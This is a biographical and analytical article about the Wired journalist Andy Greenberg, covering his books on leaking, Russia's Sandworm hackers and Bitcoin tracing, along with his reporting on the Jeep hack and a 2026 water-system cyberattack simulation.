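# Andy Greenberg: Wired's reporter on hacking, his three books and his coverage of AI

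## From Forbes to Wired, and the book on leakers

Andy Greenberg is an American journalist and a senior writer at the US technology magazine Wired. He covers hacking, surveillance, privacy and digital crime, and now AI as well. He has written three books: *This Machine Kills Secrets* (2012), on leaking; *Sandworm* (2019), on a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence; and *Tracers in the Dark* (2022), on how investigators learned to follow Bitcoin payments. The two later books and Wired's excerpts from them have won two Gerald Loeb Awards, US prizes for business and financial journalism, according to Hachette's author biography, *Andy Greenberg*.

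Greenberg majored in philosophy at Haverford College in Pennsylvania and graduated in 2004. According to *Getting the WikiLeaks Story*, a profile in the college's magazine, he spent two summers learning Mandarin, won a fellowship to translate for an environmental nonprofit in Beijing, and began freelancing there for Time Out Beijing and the South China Morning Post. He then entered the graduate journalism program at New York University. Robert Boynton, who taught him magazine writing there, suggested business reporting because that was where the jobs were. Greenberg interned at Forbes, the business magazine, and was working there full time six months before he finished his degree.

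At Forbes, Greenberg wrote five to ten blog posts a week, each about 400 words, and occasionally a magazine piece ten times as long. He was still there in December 2013, when the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ introduced him as a Forbes reporter in *Bitcoin and the dark web* (2013). By July 2015 he was at Wired.

### Three Forbes stories

WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents from anonymous sources, released about 390,000 classified US files on the Iraq war in October 2010 and began releasing State Department cables in November (Democracy Now!, 2010). Greenberg negotiated through intermediaries for more than two months to get an interview with the site's founder, Julian Assange. He flew to Iceland to talk to sources and waited there for instructions until he heard that he could have 45 minutes with Assange in London. Assange ignored an aide who pleaded with him to leave, and the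 interview lasted two hours.

Assange said in the interview that WikiLeaks would publish documents from a major US bank early in 2011. He compared them to the emails that helped bring down the energy company Enron, according to a summary by the Canadian Journalism Foundation. Forbes put the story on its cover, and the interview drew nearly a million views online, according to Kirkus Reviews' piece on *This Machine Kills Secrets*. Literary agents contacted Greenberg, and he had a book deal in less than a month.

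The bank documents never came out. Many people had guessed that the bank was Bank of America, and the introduction to *One On One*, an October 2012 interview with Greenberg, puts the resulting fall in the bank's market value at $3.5 billion. That figure comes from a repost on an anonymous blog, so it deserves some caution. Greenberg had accurately reported what Assange told him, but the only evidence for the planned release was Assange's promise.

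In spring 2012 Greenberg wrote about Vupen, a French company that sold hacking techniques to governments. The trade is possible because large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider run code on someone else's machine. A technique for doing so is called an exploit, and attackers commonly use it to install malware, which is software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer. Once the program's maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch that protects users who install it from that exploit. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about or has not had time to fix. Because even careful users have no patch to install, a zero-day is very valuable to a spy, but only until someone tells the maker.

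Greenberg explained the prices on the radio in WRVO's *Hacking For Sale* (2012). Software companies usually paid a few thousand dollars for news of a flaw, and their hacking contests paid up to $60,000 for one exploit. A seller who kept the exploit secret and sold it to a government agency could get ten or even a hundred times as much. Vupen's customers paid $100,000 a year just to subscribe, according to Gizmodo's *Which Government Spies Are Buying These Shameless Hackers’ Secrets?*. Vupen said it sold only to NATO governments and their partners, but Gizmodo doubted that anyone could enforce that limit. Brokers told Greenberg that the United States was the biggest buyer, though no US agency would discuss it with him.

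Greenberg was struck by how openly Vupen talked about the business, which he did not think was new. He also said on air, "I would rather just see all of us have more secure software." When asked whether a government should arm itself, he said the question was fair but that patching would level the field better than an arms race. Krebs on Security (2013) reported in March that the story had won the Security Bloggers Network's award for the year's best single blog post or podcast.

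Greenberg and Ryan Mac's profile of Palantir, "Big Brother's Brain", appeared in August 2013, two months after the first disclosures from Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Palantir sells software for searching and connecting large amounts of data, including personal data, but its chief executive, Alex Karp, told Forbes that some parts of life, including his own marijuana use and love affairs, were none of the government's business. The Intercept's *How Peter Thiel's Palantir Helped the NSA Spy on the Whole World* (2017) repeated the remark with some scorn and described Karp as playing the "privacy lamb". Talking Biz News reported that the profile was one of four finalists for the 2014 Loeb award for magazines, and that the awards drew more than 480 entries across all categories that year.

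### *This Machine Kills Secrets*

Dutton published the book in September 2012. The title adapts the slogan on the folk singer Woody Guthrie's guitar, "This machine kills fascists". Greenberg begins with two leakers. Daniel Ellsberg photocopied the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, page by page, and gave them to newspapers in 1971. Chelsea Manning, a US Army private, copied hundreds of thousands of files from military networks in 2010 and sent them to WikiLeaks over the internet.

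Greenberg argues that institutions can no longer prevent leaks on a grand scale because of two changes in technology since Ellsberg's leak. Documents became digital, which made information "frictionlessly mobile, fundamentally leakable", a phrase of his that Brooke quotes in *Rise of the Keyboard Warriors*. Cryptography, the science of secret writing, also gave sources a way to hand over files without revealing who they were, whereas Ellsberg had to deal with reporters face to face.

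Most of the book is about the people who built that technology. The cypherpunks were a movement that began in the early 1990s and promoted cryptography as a way to shift power from institutions to individuals. In a podcast interview, Technology Liberation Front's *Andy Greenberg* (2013), Greenberg called them radical libertarians and contrasted Tim May, a founder and hard-line libertarian, with Phil Zimmermann, the movement's hero. Zimmermann wrote PGP, the first encryption program that ordinary people could use, but he was not a libertarian and was not comfortable with the cypherpunks. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, arguing that drug traffickers and terrorists would use it, but failed. Assange read the cypherpunks' mailing list and sometimes wrote to it.

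Anonymity explains how a movement devoted to secrecy led to a site that exposes secrets. A tool that hides individuals from an institution also hides an employee who leaks the institution's files.

The book opens with a cast list of more than twenty names, which 404 Tech Support (2013) reproduced. It includes David Chaum, who devised a way to send untraceable email in 1981, and Julf Helsingius, a Finn who ran an early service for anonymous messages. It also includes John Young, who had been posting leaked documents on his site Cryptome for ten years before WikiLeaks existed. The list ends with the imitators of WikiLeaks: Daniel Domscheit-Berg, who left it to start a rival, OpenLeaks, and two Bulgarian journalists with their own leak site. Greenberg also wrote about an engineer known only as the Architect, who had designed the systems of at least two leak sites. Penguin, the book's British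 publisher, advertised that part as a scoop.

Greenberg did much of this reporting in person. He interviewed leading figures from the 1990s fights over encryption and corresponded with one who was in prison. His sympathies were fairly plain. When Newsday asked what he would change in New York, he proposed an app for sending the city recordings of how its employees, including police, behave, and said that "everyone should be able to keep tabs on authority".

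### How a source can submit documents anonymously

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. In older systems both sides needed the same key, so they first had to meet or trust a courier, which doesn't help a source who has never met the journalist. Public-key encryption, invented in the 1970s, removed that need. The receiver makes a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it.

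A toy example of RSA, the best-known method, shows how this is possible. Take the primes 3 and 11. The public key is their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To encrypt the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver's private exponent is 7. Dividing 31⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the 7, so keys this small are not secure. Real keys commonly use primes of about 300 digits, and nobody has publicly split a product of that size.

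This hides what the message says. It does not hide that a certain computer in a certain ministry connected to a leak site at ten past four, and for an investigator that may be enough. Tor, a free network whose name originally stood for "the onion router", deals with this second problem. A submission through it goes roughly as follows:

1. The source opens the leak site in Tor's browser. The software picks three relays from the thousands of computers that volunteers run for the network.
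2. It wraps the data in three layers of encryption, one for each relay.
3. The first relay takes off the outer layer. It can see the source's network address, but inside it finds only another locked packet and the address of the second relay.
4. The second relay takes off its layer and passes the rest to the third. It knows its two neighbors and nothing else.
5. The third relay takes off the last of the three layers and sends the data on. It never learns where the data came from.
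6. The leak site can sit behind relays of its own. The two chains then meet in the middle, and neither side learns the other's network address.
7. The source uploads the files, and the site gives a random code phrase in return, with which the source can come back later for questions. Before publishing, the staff remove hidden details from the files, such as an author's name.

Tor's protection has gaps. Someone who can watch both the source's connection and the site's may link the two by matching the timing and size of the traffic. Tor also protects only the connection, so it has no effect on the employer's records of who opened the file or on what the source tells other people. Manning was caught because she described the leak in online chats to Adrian Lamo, a hacker, who reported her.

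### Reviews, and leaking since 2012

Reviewers mostly admired the reporting in *This Machine Kills Secrets*. The New York Journal of Books reviewer expected it to remain one of the most comprehensive books on whistleblowing and cryptography for years. The New York Times Book Review made it an Editors' Choice, and The Verge later put it on a list of the ten greatest tech books. Penguin Random House lists both honors, along with praise from Evgeny Morozov, who reviewed the book for the Times.

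The review was more mixed than that. In *And the firewalls came tumbling down*, Morozov called the book well reported and its technical explanations largely successful, but thought the reporting left too little room for analysis. He also had two objections to the thesis. First, a leak site needs a public profile to attract sources, and that profile exposes it to informers, lawsuits and cyberattacks, so anonymity for the source might be "the easiest step". Second, institutions can use technology too, including to find leakers. Joe Muto, a Fox News employee who leaked footage to the blog Gawker in 2012, believed he was anonymous, but Fox checked who on its network had retrieved the footage and found him in less than 48 hours. Morozov acknowledged that Greenberg had described some early attempts to detect leakers automatically, but thought he had given too little weight to institutions' defences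 against leaks.

Later events provided evidence for both men's views. The Snowden disclosures came nine months after publication and were the kind of mass leak that Greenberg had predicted. Snowden used encrypted email to reach journalists, but he then met them in Hong Kong and gave his name, so his case is little evidence of whether a source can stay hidden. His documents also showed that intelligence agencies had worked to break and undermine internet encryption. The Online News Association's *Surveillance* (2014) describes the ProPublica series that reported this.

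A better test is the Panama Papers of 2016, about 11.5 million documents from a law firm that set up offshore companies. The source contacted a German newspaper under the name John Doe, insisted on encrypted channels, and has never been publicly identified. By then, ordinary newsrooms had also adopted submission systems. The New Yorker opened one in 2013, and many other outlets now run its successor, SecureDrop, which works much like the steps above. OpenLeaks never became a serious rival to WikiLeaks. Greenberg was right about the tools, but newspapers took over much of the work he had seen new leak sites doing.

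The case of Reality Winner is a counterexample. Winner, an NSA contractor, printed a classified report in 2017 and mailed it to The Intercept. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the document and that only Winner had been in email contact with the outlet. A court sentenced her to more than five years in prison. Her case resembled Muto's, with heavier consequences, and encryption between source and newsroom would not have changed the print log. Assange's case supports Morozov's other objection. He spent years in a London prison fighting extradition and left in 2024 after agreeing to plead guilty to a US charge. Cryptography did change how leaks are sent, but it does little for a source whose employer keeps good records and who is one of only six people to have handled a document.

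### The Jeep

On July 21, 2015, Wired published Greenberg's account of driving a Jeep Cherokee on a highway near St. Louis while two researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of it from miles away. Miller was a security engineer at Twitter who had worked for the NSA, and Valasek directed vehicle security research at the consultancy IOActive. They turned on the air vents, the music and the wipers. Then they cut the transmission, and the car lost speed with trucks coming up behind. They had used the internet connection of the dashboard entertainment system to break into it, and from there they could reach the parts that control the car.

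Miller and Valasek had been sharing their findings with the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, for months, and the company had quietly released a patch on July 16, five days before the article. Owners had to install it from a USB drive or go to a dealer. Three days after the article, the company announced a recall. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2015) it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, covers 1,416,376 vehicles; the two had estimated hundreds of thousands. Fiat Chrysler conceded no defect, entering zero as the share of vehicles that had one, and said it was acting to protect its customers. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*, it also said that no unlawful remote hack of its vehicles had ever taken place in the real world.

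It is hard to tell how much of this was Greenberg's doing. The patch came before the story, and *Jeep Hack* (Matthews, 2015) relayed a USA Today report that the government had pressed for the recall. But the company had still not issued a recall on July 22, and it did so by July 24. The recall also reached people whom a quiet download might well have missed. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report* (2017) lists 1,397,612 vehicles fixed by July 2017, nearly 99 percent.

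Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the SPY Car Act on the day the article appeared, so the article cannot have prompted it. The bill would have told regulators to set standards for cars, including requirements to isolate critical software and to carry equipment that detects and stops an attack as it happens. It would also have put a security and privacy rating on the window sticker. *Sens. Blumenthal, Markey Introduce Legislation to Protect Drivers*, the announcement from Blumenthal's office, draws on an earlier report in which Markey found that only two of 16 carmakers could detect and respond to an attack in real time. It also contains a statement from Miller and Valasek, so the senators and the researchers had evidently been in touch. ProPublica's *S.1806* records that the bill went no further. Markey introduced a new version in 2019.

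Many readers were angrier at the test than at the car. Hackett (2015), in *Wired Jeep hack*, collected complaints that the other drivers on the highway had not agreed to take part and that a deserted parking lot or a test track would have been enough. One viewer apparently called the police. Miller said in Wired's video that they had been as safe as they could be. Hackett did not accept this, though he thought the state of car security was the greater danger. The security researcher Robert Graham defended the demonstration, arguing that the risk was small and the benefit very large.

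PBS News Hour asked Greenberg the next day whether a freeway had been the smartest choice. "In retrospect, maybe not," he said. He had not known what the researchers were going to do, and they had not known that the road would have no shoulder where they cut the transmission. He said they might all have chosen a closed course had they known how it would go. He still thought it important to show how frightening such an attack could be, and nobody was hurt. He conceded most of the complaint. A closed course would have proved the same flaw, and the highway made the demonstration more frightening partly by putting people at risk who had no part in the story.

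## Sandworm: reporting on Russia's cyberattacks

In late 2016 Greenberg began looking for a cyberattack on a whole country. Wired had asked him to find out whether hackers had ever done enough damage to count as cyberwar, according to the podcast Darknet Diaries. He settled on Ukraine, where hackers had wiped computers at media companies and government agencies and twice cut off the electricity. Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and was fighting a war in the country's east.

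Greenberg spent six months reporting in the United States and Ukraine for "Lights Out: How an Entire Nation Became Russia's Test Lab for Cyberwar", the cover story of Wired's July 2017 issue. The article presented a theory held by security analysts that Russia was using Ukraine "as a cyberwar testing ground" (quoted in Axios, 2017). If the theory was right, the same methods would appear elsewhere. Greenberg followed the article with a long piece on one attack, NotPetya, in August 2018 and the book *Sandworm* in November 2019.

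### The blackouts of 2015 and 2016

Sandworm is a hacking unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The US security company iSIGHT Partners named it after finding words from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* in the group's malware in 2014. One was Arrakis, the desert planet where the sandworms live. These words helped researchers connect break-ins that had looked unrelated.

On December 23, 2015, operators at a utility in western Ukraine watched the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open one circuit breaker after another. The hackers had got in months earlier through emails with infected Microsoft Office attachments, then collected the passwords they needed to run the controls remotely. They hit three utilities that afternoon, wiped computers and flooded a call center with fake calls so that customers could not get through. More than 250,000 people lost power, according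 to Axios. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored power within about six hours.

The second blackout, in December 2016, lasted only about an hour, but it worried specialists more. This time malware, rather than a hacker moving someone's cursor, sent commands to the equipment at a transmission station north of Kyiv. It used the equipment's own protocols, so the hackers could in principle adapt it to other grids. Researchers at the security company Dragos later found that the malware also tried to disable protective relays, the devices that cut the power when a current becomes dangerous. Without them, engineers restoring power by hand might have burned out their own equipment. The attempt to disable the relays apparently failed because of a coding mistake.

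### How NotPetya spread

M.E.Doc is an accounting program that most companies doing business in Ukraine used to file their taxes. Linkos Group, a small family firm in Kyiv, sold it and sent out updates from a server in its building. Hackers took control of that server, and on June 27, 2017, the day before a national holiday, they used it to send malware to M.E.Doc's customers. The malware arrived as an ordinary update, so nobody had to open a suspicious attachment.

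The malware had two ways of spreading from the first computer to others. One used Mimikatz, a tool by the French researcher Benjamin Delpy that pulls passwords out of a Windows computer's memory. If an administrator had logged in to that computer, the malware could log in as the administrator everywhere else, even on fully patched machines. The other was EternalBlue, a technique for running code remotely on Windows computers, which the NSA had developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. Microsoft had patched the flaw a month earlier, so it was no longer a zero-day by June, but many organizations had not installed the patch. EternalBlue could get the malware into one unpatched machine, where Mimikatz could find a password that would open the rest of the network.

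The malware then encrypted each computer's disk and showed a demand for $300 in Bitcoin. It looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Researchers at first mistook it for a known kind called Petya, and named it NotPetya when they saw it was different. Paying did not help, because the attackers could not restore the files.

Greenberg spent about nine months tracking down people who had lived through the attack. Oleksiy Yasinsky, a Ukrainian forensic analyst, told him that when he arrived at Oschadbank, a large bank, the malware had locked about 90 percent of its computers and the staff were in shock. Pavlo Bondarenko, an IT administrator at the health ministry, took the ministry's network offline early and probably saved it. He then could not get home because the subway's card readers were down. He tried one cash machine after another before finding one that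 worked, which had a long line and a low withdrawal limit. The grocery store's payment system had failed too, and he began to wonder whether he had enough cash to eat for a week.

The malware could enter any foreign company's network through a computer in Ukraine that ran M.E.Doc. It reached the drugmaker Merck, FedEx, the French building-materials group Saint-Gobain and the food company Mondelez. It also did serious damage in Russia, including at the state oil company Rosneft. The hackers had targeted Ukraine, but they had either lost control of the malware or not cared much where it spread.

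### Maersk and the $10 billion estimate

Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya, the Most Devastating Cyberattack in History* (2018) centers on Maersk, the Danish company that was then the world's largest container shipper. The company had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Odesa office. Within hours, NotPetya had shut down much of Maersk's worldwide network, and trucks were backing up outside port terminals whose gates no longer worked.

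Maersk had backups of most of its data but not of its domain controllers, the servers that hold the list of users and control who may log in to what. It had about 150 of them, each meant to serve as a backup for the others. That protects against the failure of one server, but NotPetya wiped all but one of them at once. The remaining one was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the malware arrived. The connection from there was too slow to send the data, and nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to the recovery team in England. Maersk's chairman later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

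Maersk put its loss at $250 million to $300 million. Joshua Corman, a US security specialist who campaigns to protect hospitals and water systems, spoke of a billion-dollar loss on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), but the company's own accounts are better evidence.

In November 2017, NYU Tandon's *Inaugural Award for Cybersecurity Journalism Honors WIRED's Andy Greenberg* (2017) put the total damage at $1 billion. The usual figure is now $10 billion, from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Greenberg for the 2018 article. The CyberWire's *Bonus* (2021), a podcast interview with Greenberg, lists losses at four companies that add up to nearly $2 billion: $870 million at Merck, $400 million at FedEx, $384 million at Saint-Gobain and $300 million at Maersk. The early estimate was therefore certainly too low. The other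 $8 billion is harder to check. Greenberg has pointed out that the best-known victims are known because they had to report their losses to shareholders, which most victims did not have to do. The $10 billion total is plausible, but the White House never published its calculation.

### Olympic Destroyer and the trail to the GRU

On February 9, 2018, ten seconds before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, Sang-jin Oh, who ran the Games' computer systems, began receiving a stream of text messages. Malware was wiping the domain controllers in the data centers in Seoul. Oh described what followed to Greenberg, who retold it on Darknet Diaries. The stadium's Wi-Fi went down, the official app stopped working and some ticket holders could not get in. Oh's staff of 150 rebuilt servers through the night, but the malware kept wiping them, and around midnight the staff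 took the whole network offline. They isolated the malware with help from the Korean security company AhnLab and had everything running again just before 8 a.m., in time for the day's events.

Other researchers found that the attack had targets beyond the stadium. Recorded Future, a US security company, identified versions of the malware built for a technology supplier to the Games. The hackers had compiled them five minutes before the versions for the organizers.

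To work out who carried out a cyberattack, analysts usually look for code or servers that a known group has used before. The malware that researchers called Olympic Destroyer contained far too many such clues. Its method of wiping files matched that of Lazarus, a North Korean group. The company Intezer traced part of the password-stealing code to hackers thought to be Chinese, while CrowdStrike saw similarities to ransomware from Russia. The Russian company Kaspersky then compared the file's Rich header, a hidden record of the tools used to build a program, with those in its collection and found an exact match with Lazarus.

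Igor Soumenkov at Kaspersky found that the header did not match the program it was attached to. It described older tools than the ones used to build the program, so somebody had copied it from the North Korean malware. This showed that the attacker wanted investigators to blame North Korea, though it did not identify the attacker. Russia had a motive, since a doping scandal had kept its team from competing under its own flag. Before the Games began, its government had also denied hacking them.

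Michael Matonis, then at the security company FireEye, got around the false clues by studying the infected Word document that had let the hackers in, instead of the malware. He linked it to similar documents sent to Ukrainian targets, then followed the servers behind them to a web address used in the 2016 hacks of US state election boards. In July 2018, US prosecutors charged an officer of GRU Unit 74455 over those hacks. ESET, a Slovak security company, found shared code that tied the second blackout to the group behind NotPetya.

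Greenberg found the people who had done this technical work, got them to explain it in detail, and combined their findings with accounts from victims and officials. Wired published Matonis's story in an excerpt from the book in October 2019. Several independent links support the conclusion, which matters because the Olympic malware had just shown that an attacker can fake a match in code. Server evidence is harder to fake after the fact, though someone patient enough could plant it too.

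A year later, in October 2020, the United States charged six GRU officers over a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer, as Stejskal and Faix record in *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*. The United Kingdom also blamed the GRU. The US charges covered both blackouts and NotPetya too, and prosecutors placed all six men in Unit 74455. The charges are only accusations, and no court has tried the six. Still, the prosecutors had access to evidence that journalists and private researchers did not, and they reached the same conclusion as Greenberg did in his book.

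### The testing ground and the silence

*Sandworm* repeats the cover story's argument that Russia was practicing in Ukraine for cyberattacks elsewhere. It also argues that Western governments encouraged worse attacks by saying nothing about the early ones.

NotPetya, which struck American companies within days of the cover story, gives the first argument less support than it seems to, because it was a weapon meant for Ukraine that spread beyond it. The Olympics attack is better evidence, because the hackers used methods they had tried in Ukraine on a global event in Korea. Greenberg told The CyberWire that it showed the pattern more directly. NYU also credited the cover story with foreseeing the Russian break-ins at US energy companies that newspapers reported in 2017. Nobody lost power in those break-ins, and US prosecutors later charged officers of a different Russian service, the FSB.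 In December 2025 destructive malware hit wind, solar and heating plants in Poland, again without causing a blackout. ESET blamed Sandworm, while Poland's national response team pointed to another Russian group.

For the second argument, Greenberg interviewed Michael Daniel and Bossert, the top cybersecurity officials under Obama and Trump, after they had left office. Both said the United States had held back from condemning the blackouts partly because it wanted to keep the option of carrying out such attacks itself. Greenberg thinks that was a mistake. He argues that Russia uses such weapons far more recklessly than the United States does, so the United States would gain more than it lost from a "Geneva Convention for cyber war." He compares the weapon to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which everyone wants to keep and nobody wants to destroy. Corman has described the same resistance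 from inside the policy world. He was giving a talk in Tel Aviv when NotPetya struck, and the next day he asked officials for at least a ban on attacks that affect hospitals.

The dates fit Greenberg's complaint. The White House first blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, almost eight months after that attack and six days after the attack on the Olympics. Governments then said nothing officially about the Olympics attack for more than two years. Unnamed officials did tell The Washington Post within weeks that Russian spies had posed as North Koreans, according to *Russia Behind Olympics Cyberattack* (Gastaldo, 2018), but an anonymous leak does not come with sanctions.

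It is much less clear whether speaking up would have stopped anything. By 2022 the United States had blamed, sanctioned and indicted members of the GRU, but Sandworm kept attacking Ukraine. Ukrainian defenders caught a new version of the grid malware in April 2022, before it could cause a blackout. That October the hackers cut power at a substation during a wave of missile strikes, and in December 2023 they knocked out Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator. Greenberg could fairly answer that the pressure came too late. But there is no case in which early pressure worked, so his claim about deterrence remains a reasonable guess.

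### Is "cyberwar" the right word?

Greenberg takes his definition of cyberwar from Richard Clarke, a former White House official, who defines it as hacking by a state to disrupt an adversary's systems. Greenberg adds features that strengthen the case for using the term, such as damage to critical infrastructure, large scale and a simultaneous physical war, all of which were present in Ukraine.

The political scientist Thomas Rid had argued for a much narrower use of the word in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013). Following the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, he defined war as violent, a means to an end and political in purpose. Rid held that no cyberattack had ever met all three conditions, and that what people called cyberwar was really sabotage, espionage or subversion. The blackouts were sabotage in his terms. Lennart Maschmeyer made a more practical objection in *The Subversive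 Trilemma* (2021), based on Sandworm's campaign. He argued that hackers want speed, intensity and control, but usually have to give up some of one to gain another. The blackouts took many months to prepare and lasted only hours, while NotPetya was fast and destructive but uncontrolled. Maschmeyer concluded that the campaign had brought Russia little strategic benefit.

The full-scale invasion mostly supports the skeptics who doubted that hacking could be a war by itself. Missiles and drones have done nearly all the damage to Ukraine's power grid since 2022, and malware has played a small supporting role. Greenberg was right that Sandworm's attacks were part of a war, and he kept drawing attention to the physical war in the east when many readers abroad had stopped noticing it.

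### Awards

The reporting on Sandworm won prizes both as magazine work and as a book:

- 2017: the first Cyber Journalism Award from NYU's Cyber Security Awareness Week, for the July 2017 cover story.
- 2019: the Gerald Loeb Award for international reporting, for the 2018 article on NotPetya.
- 2020: the Overseas Press Club's Cornelius Ryan Citation for Excellence, which Penguin Random House lists for the book. The citation goes to a runner-up for the club's prize for books on international affairs.
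- 2021: a place in the Cybersecurity Canon Hall of Fame, a list of recommended books on the subject, as one of five chosen that year.

Publishers' biographies also list a Sigma Delta Chi Award from the Society of Professional Journalists and prizes from the Deadline Club, the society's New York chapter, but they differ on the number of Deadline Club prizes.

### The water war game

In July 2026 Greenberg returned to attacks on basic services with an article about a simulated Chinese cyberattack on the United States. Corman ran the two-day simulation near Times Square for insurance companies that wanted to test themselves against a national cyberattack. He let Greenberg watch under the Chatham House rule, so Greenberg could report what people said but not who said it. In the scenario, the attack disables thousands of American water facilities, and the insurers have to decide who gets money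 first. This Week in Security's *july 12 2026 edition* (2026) called the article "excellent fly-on-the-wall reporting" and noted that the organizers had designed the game to overwhelm the players.

The scenario builds on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water systems. The group mostly uses valid accounts and tools already on a network, a method called "living off the land", according to a paper from Auburn University. This leaves little malware for defenders to find. One early sign was a break-in at a water system on Guam, a US island with large military bases. Microsoft detected it in late 2022 and US intelligence agencies attributed it to China, according to The Washington Post's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026).

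Corman thinks that in a war over Taiwan, Volt Typhoon would aim to delay the movement of American troops and cause enough chaos in the United States to turn the public against intervening. That would explain why it broke into the utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000 with no military base. Volt Typhoon is harder to report on than NotPetya because it has not yet used its access to destroy anything, so Greenberg had only a simulation to work from and no victims to interview.

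The simulation can show who would run out of money, people or ideas, but not how likely such an attack is, because the organizers chose its size. Corman is also an advocate. He leads a project on protecting water systems and hospitals, and he had testified to Congress about the threat in May, in *Research-Driven Resilience* (Corman, 2026). He says a hospital can keep going for only two to four hours without water, and that about 6,000 of the country's 151,000 water facilities supply a hospital. He wants to protect those first, often with physical equipment that prevents the worst damage even after hackers get in. He estimates that this would cost under $10,000 for a town with a hospital, and he considers the work urgent partly because AI tools are making this kind of hacking easier.

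Real attacks followed within weeks, though they did not appear to come from China. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that hackers struck more than 30 water systems in Minnesota in late July. In the town of Braham, an operator arrived on a Monday morning to find the treatment plant's pump stopped. Utilities in at least six other states had break-ins too. According to Lawfare, the intruders locked operators out of control devices connected to the internet, and some places had flooding or had to tell residents to boil their water. The damage was far smaller than in the war game. Utilities switched to manual operation, much as the Ukrainian crews had done in 2015, and a former White House official told KQED's *How Prepared Are We for Cyberattacks on Cities, Water Systems?* (2026) that there was no sign of contaminated drinking water. She said everything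 pointed to Iran, with which the United States was at war. By mid-August the US government had not formally named anyone.

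## Tracers in the Dark: how Bitcoin users were identified

In 2011 Greenberg wrote in Forbes that Bitcoin was potentially untraceable. He admits at the start of his third book, *Tracers in the Dark*, which Doubleday published in November 2022, that he had it exactly wrong. Bitcoin is a digital currency that works without a bank. Instead, its users share a public ledger, the blockchain, which records every transaction. The entries show addresses, which are long strings of characters, rather than names. Many early users thought this made them anonymous, as did Greenberg, who was then writing about the cypherpunks and their hopes for untraceable money.

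The book argues that the blockchain became a trap for these users. Nobody can delete an entry, so an investigator who discovers a new technique in 2020 can use it on a payment from 2012. In a podcast interview also titled *Tracers in the Dark*, Greenberg told Ducklin that anyone hiding had to be "perfect for all time", while the investigators only had to be smart and persistent.

Greenberg came to the story around 2020, when he noticed that the US Justice Department kept mentioning Chainalysis, a company that sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, in its announcements of big arrests. He talked to the company and then to its customers in law enforcement. His main characters became agents of IRS Criminal Investigation, the branch of the US tax agency that carries guns and makes arrests, which he had barely heard of before. In CyberScoop's *Andy Greenberg on how 'Tracers in the Dark' found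 the dark web's worst criminals*, he guessed that the agents were willing to talk because they were a little tired of nobody having told their part of the story.

### From addresses to a name

Much of the method comes from Sarah Meiklejohn, a doctoral student at the University of California San Diego when she and her colleagues analyzed the whole blockchain in 2013. It then held 16 million transactions and 12 million addresses. *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, 2013) showed how to group addresses by owner and then put names on the groups.

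Suppose a man has received 3 bitcoins at address A and 2 at address B, and wants to pay 4 to a drug market at address M. Neither A nor B holds enough, so his software spends from both in one transaction. He has to spend each sum whole and take change, as with banknotes. Ignoring the small fee, 5 bitcoins go in, 4 go to M, and 1 comes back to him at a new address, C.

When one Bitcoin transaction spends from two addresses, A and B, they probably have the same owner, because spending from an address requires its private key and people rarely share those. This inference fails when several people deliberately combine their payments in one transaction to confuse anyone watching. It can also mislead investigators when the addresses belong to an exchange, a business that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money, because an exchange holds the keys for thousands of customers.

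Then she looks at where the money went. M has received payments before, but C has never appeared on the blockchain. Bitcoin software often creates a new address for change, so C is probably the buyer's too, and she adds it to his group. This step is easier to get wrong. If M had also been new, she could not have told which address received the change. If the market had used a new address and the buyer had sent his change to an old one, she would have added the market's address to the buyer's group by mistake.

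She still doesn't have any names. To find out who runs M, she can buy something from the market and see which address receives her payment. To identify the buyer, she can wait until he sends the bitcoin at C to an exchange. Nearly all exchanges now check their customers' identity, so she may be able to subpoena a copy of the account holder's driver's license. But the account holder might be someone the buyer owed money to, or someone whose documents a criminal had stolen.

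Earlier researchers had grouped addresses that people spent from together. Meiklejohn's team added a new rule for finding change, and made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services. The team bought coffee and a used CD by the band Boston. One service that promised to disguise the origin of bitcoins stole the team's money. From these transactions, the team identified the owners of 1,070 addresses directly, and with the grouping rules it could do the same for more than 1.8 million.

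In the researchers' first attempt, 13 percent of the addresses labeled as change later received money again, which suggested that the labels were wrong. Many of these cases turned out to be harmless, because a popular dice game paid winnings back to the address that had placed the bet. After allowing for this and waiting a week before labeling anything, the team reduced the rate to 0.17 percent. Because one wrong link merges two whole groups, the remaining errors still joined Silk Road with the largest exchange and several other unrelated services in one false group of 1.6 million addresses. The researchers had to tighten the rule again and remove some bad links by hand.

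With the corrected rule, the team followed 3,171 bitcoins that a hacker had stolen from the gambling site Betcoin in 2012. The thief left the money alone for almost a year and then began to spend it in small amounts, sending the change to a new address each time. Within 20 steps, some of the coins had reached two exchanges that could have told police who owned the receiving accounts. Other thieves were more careful, and the team lost track of them.

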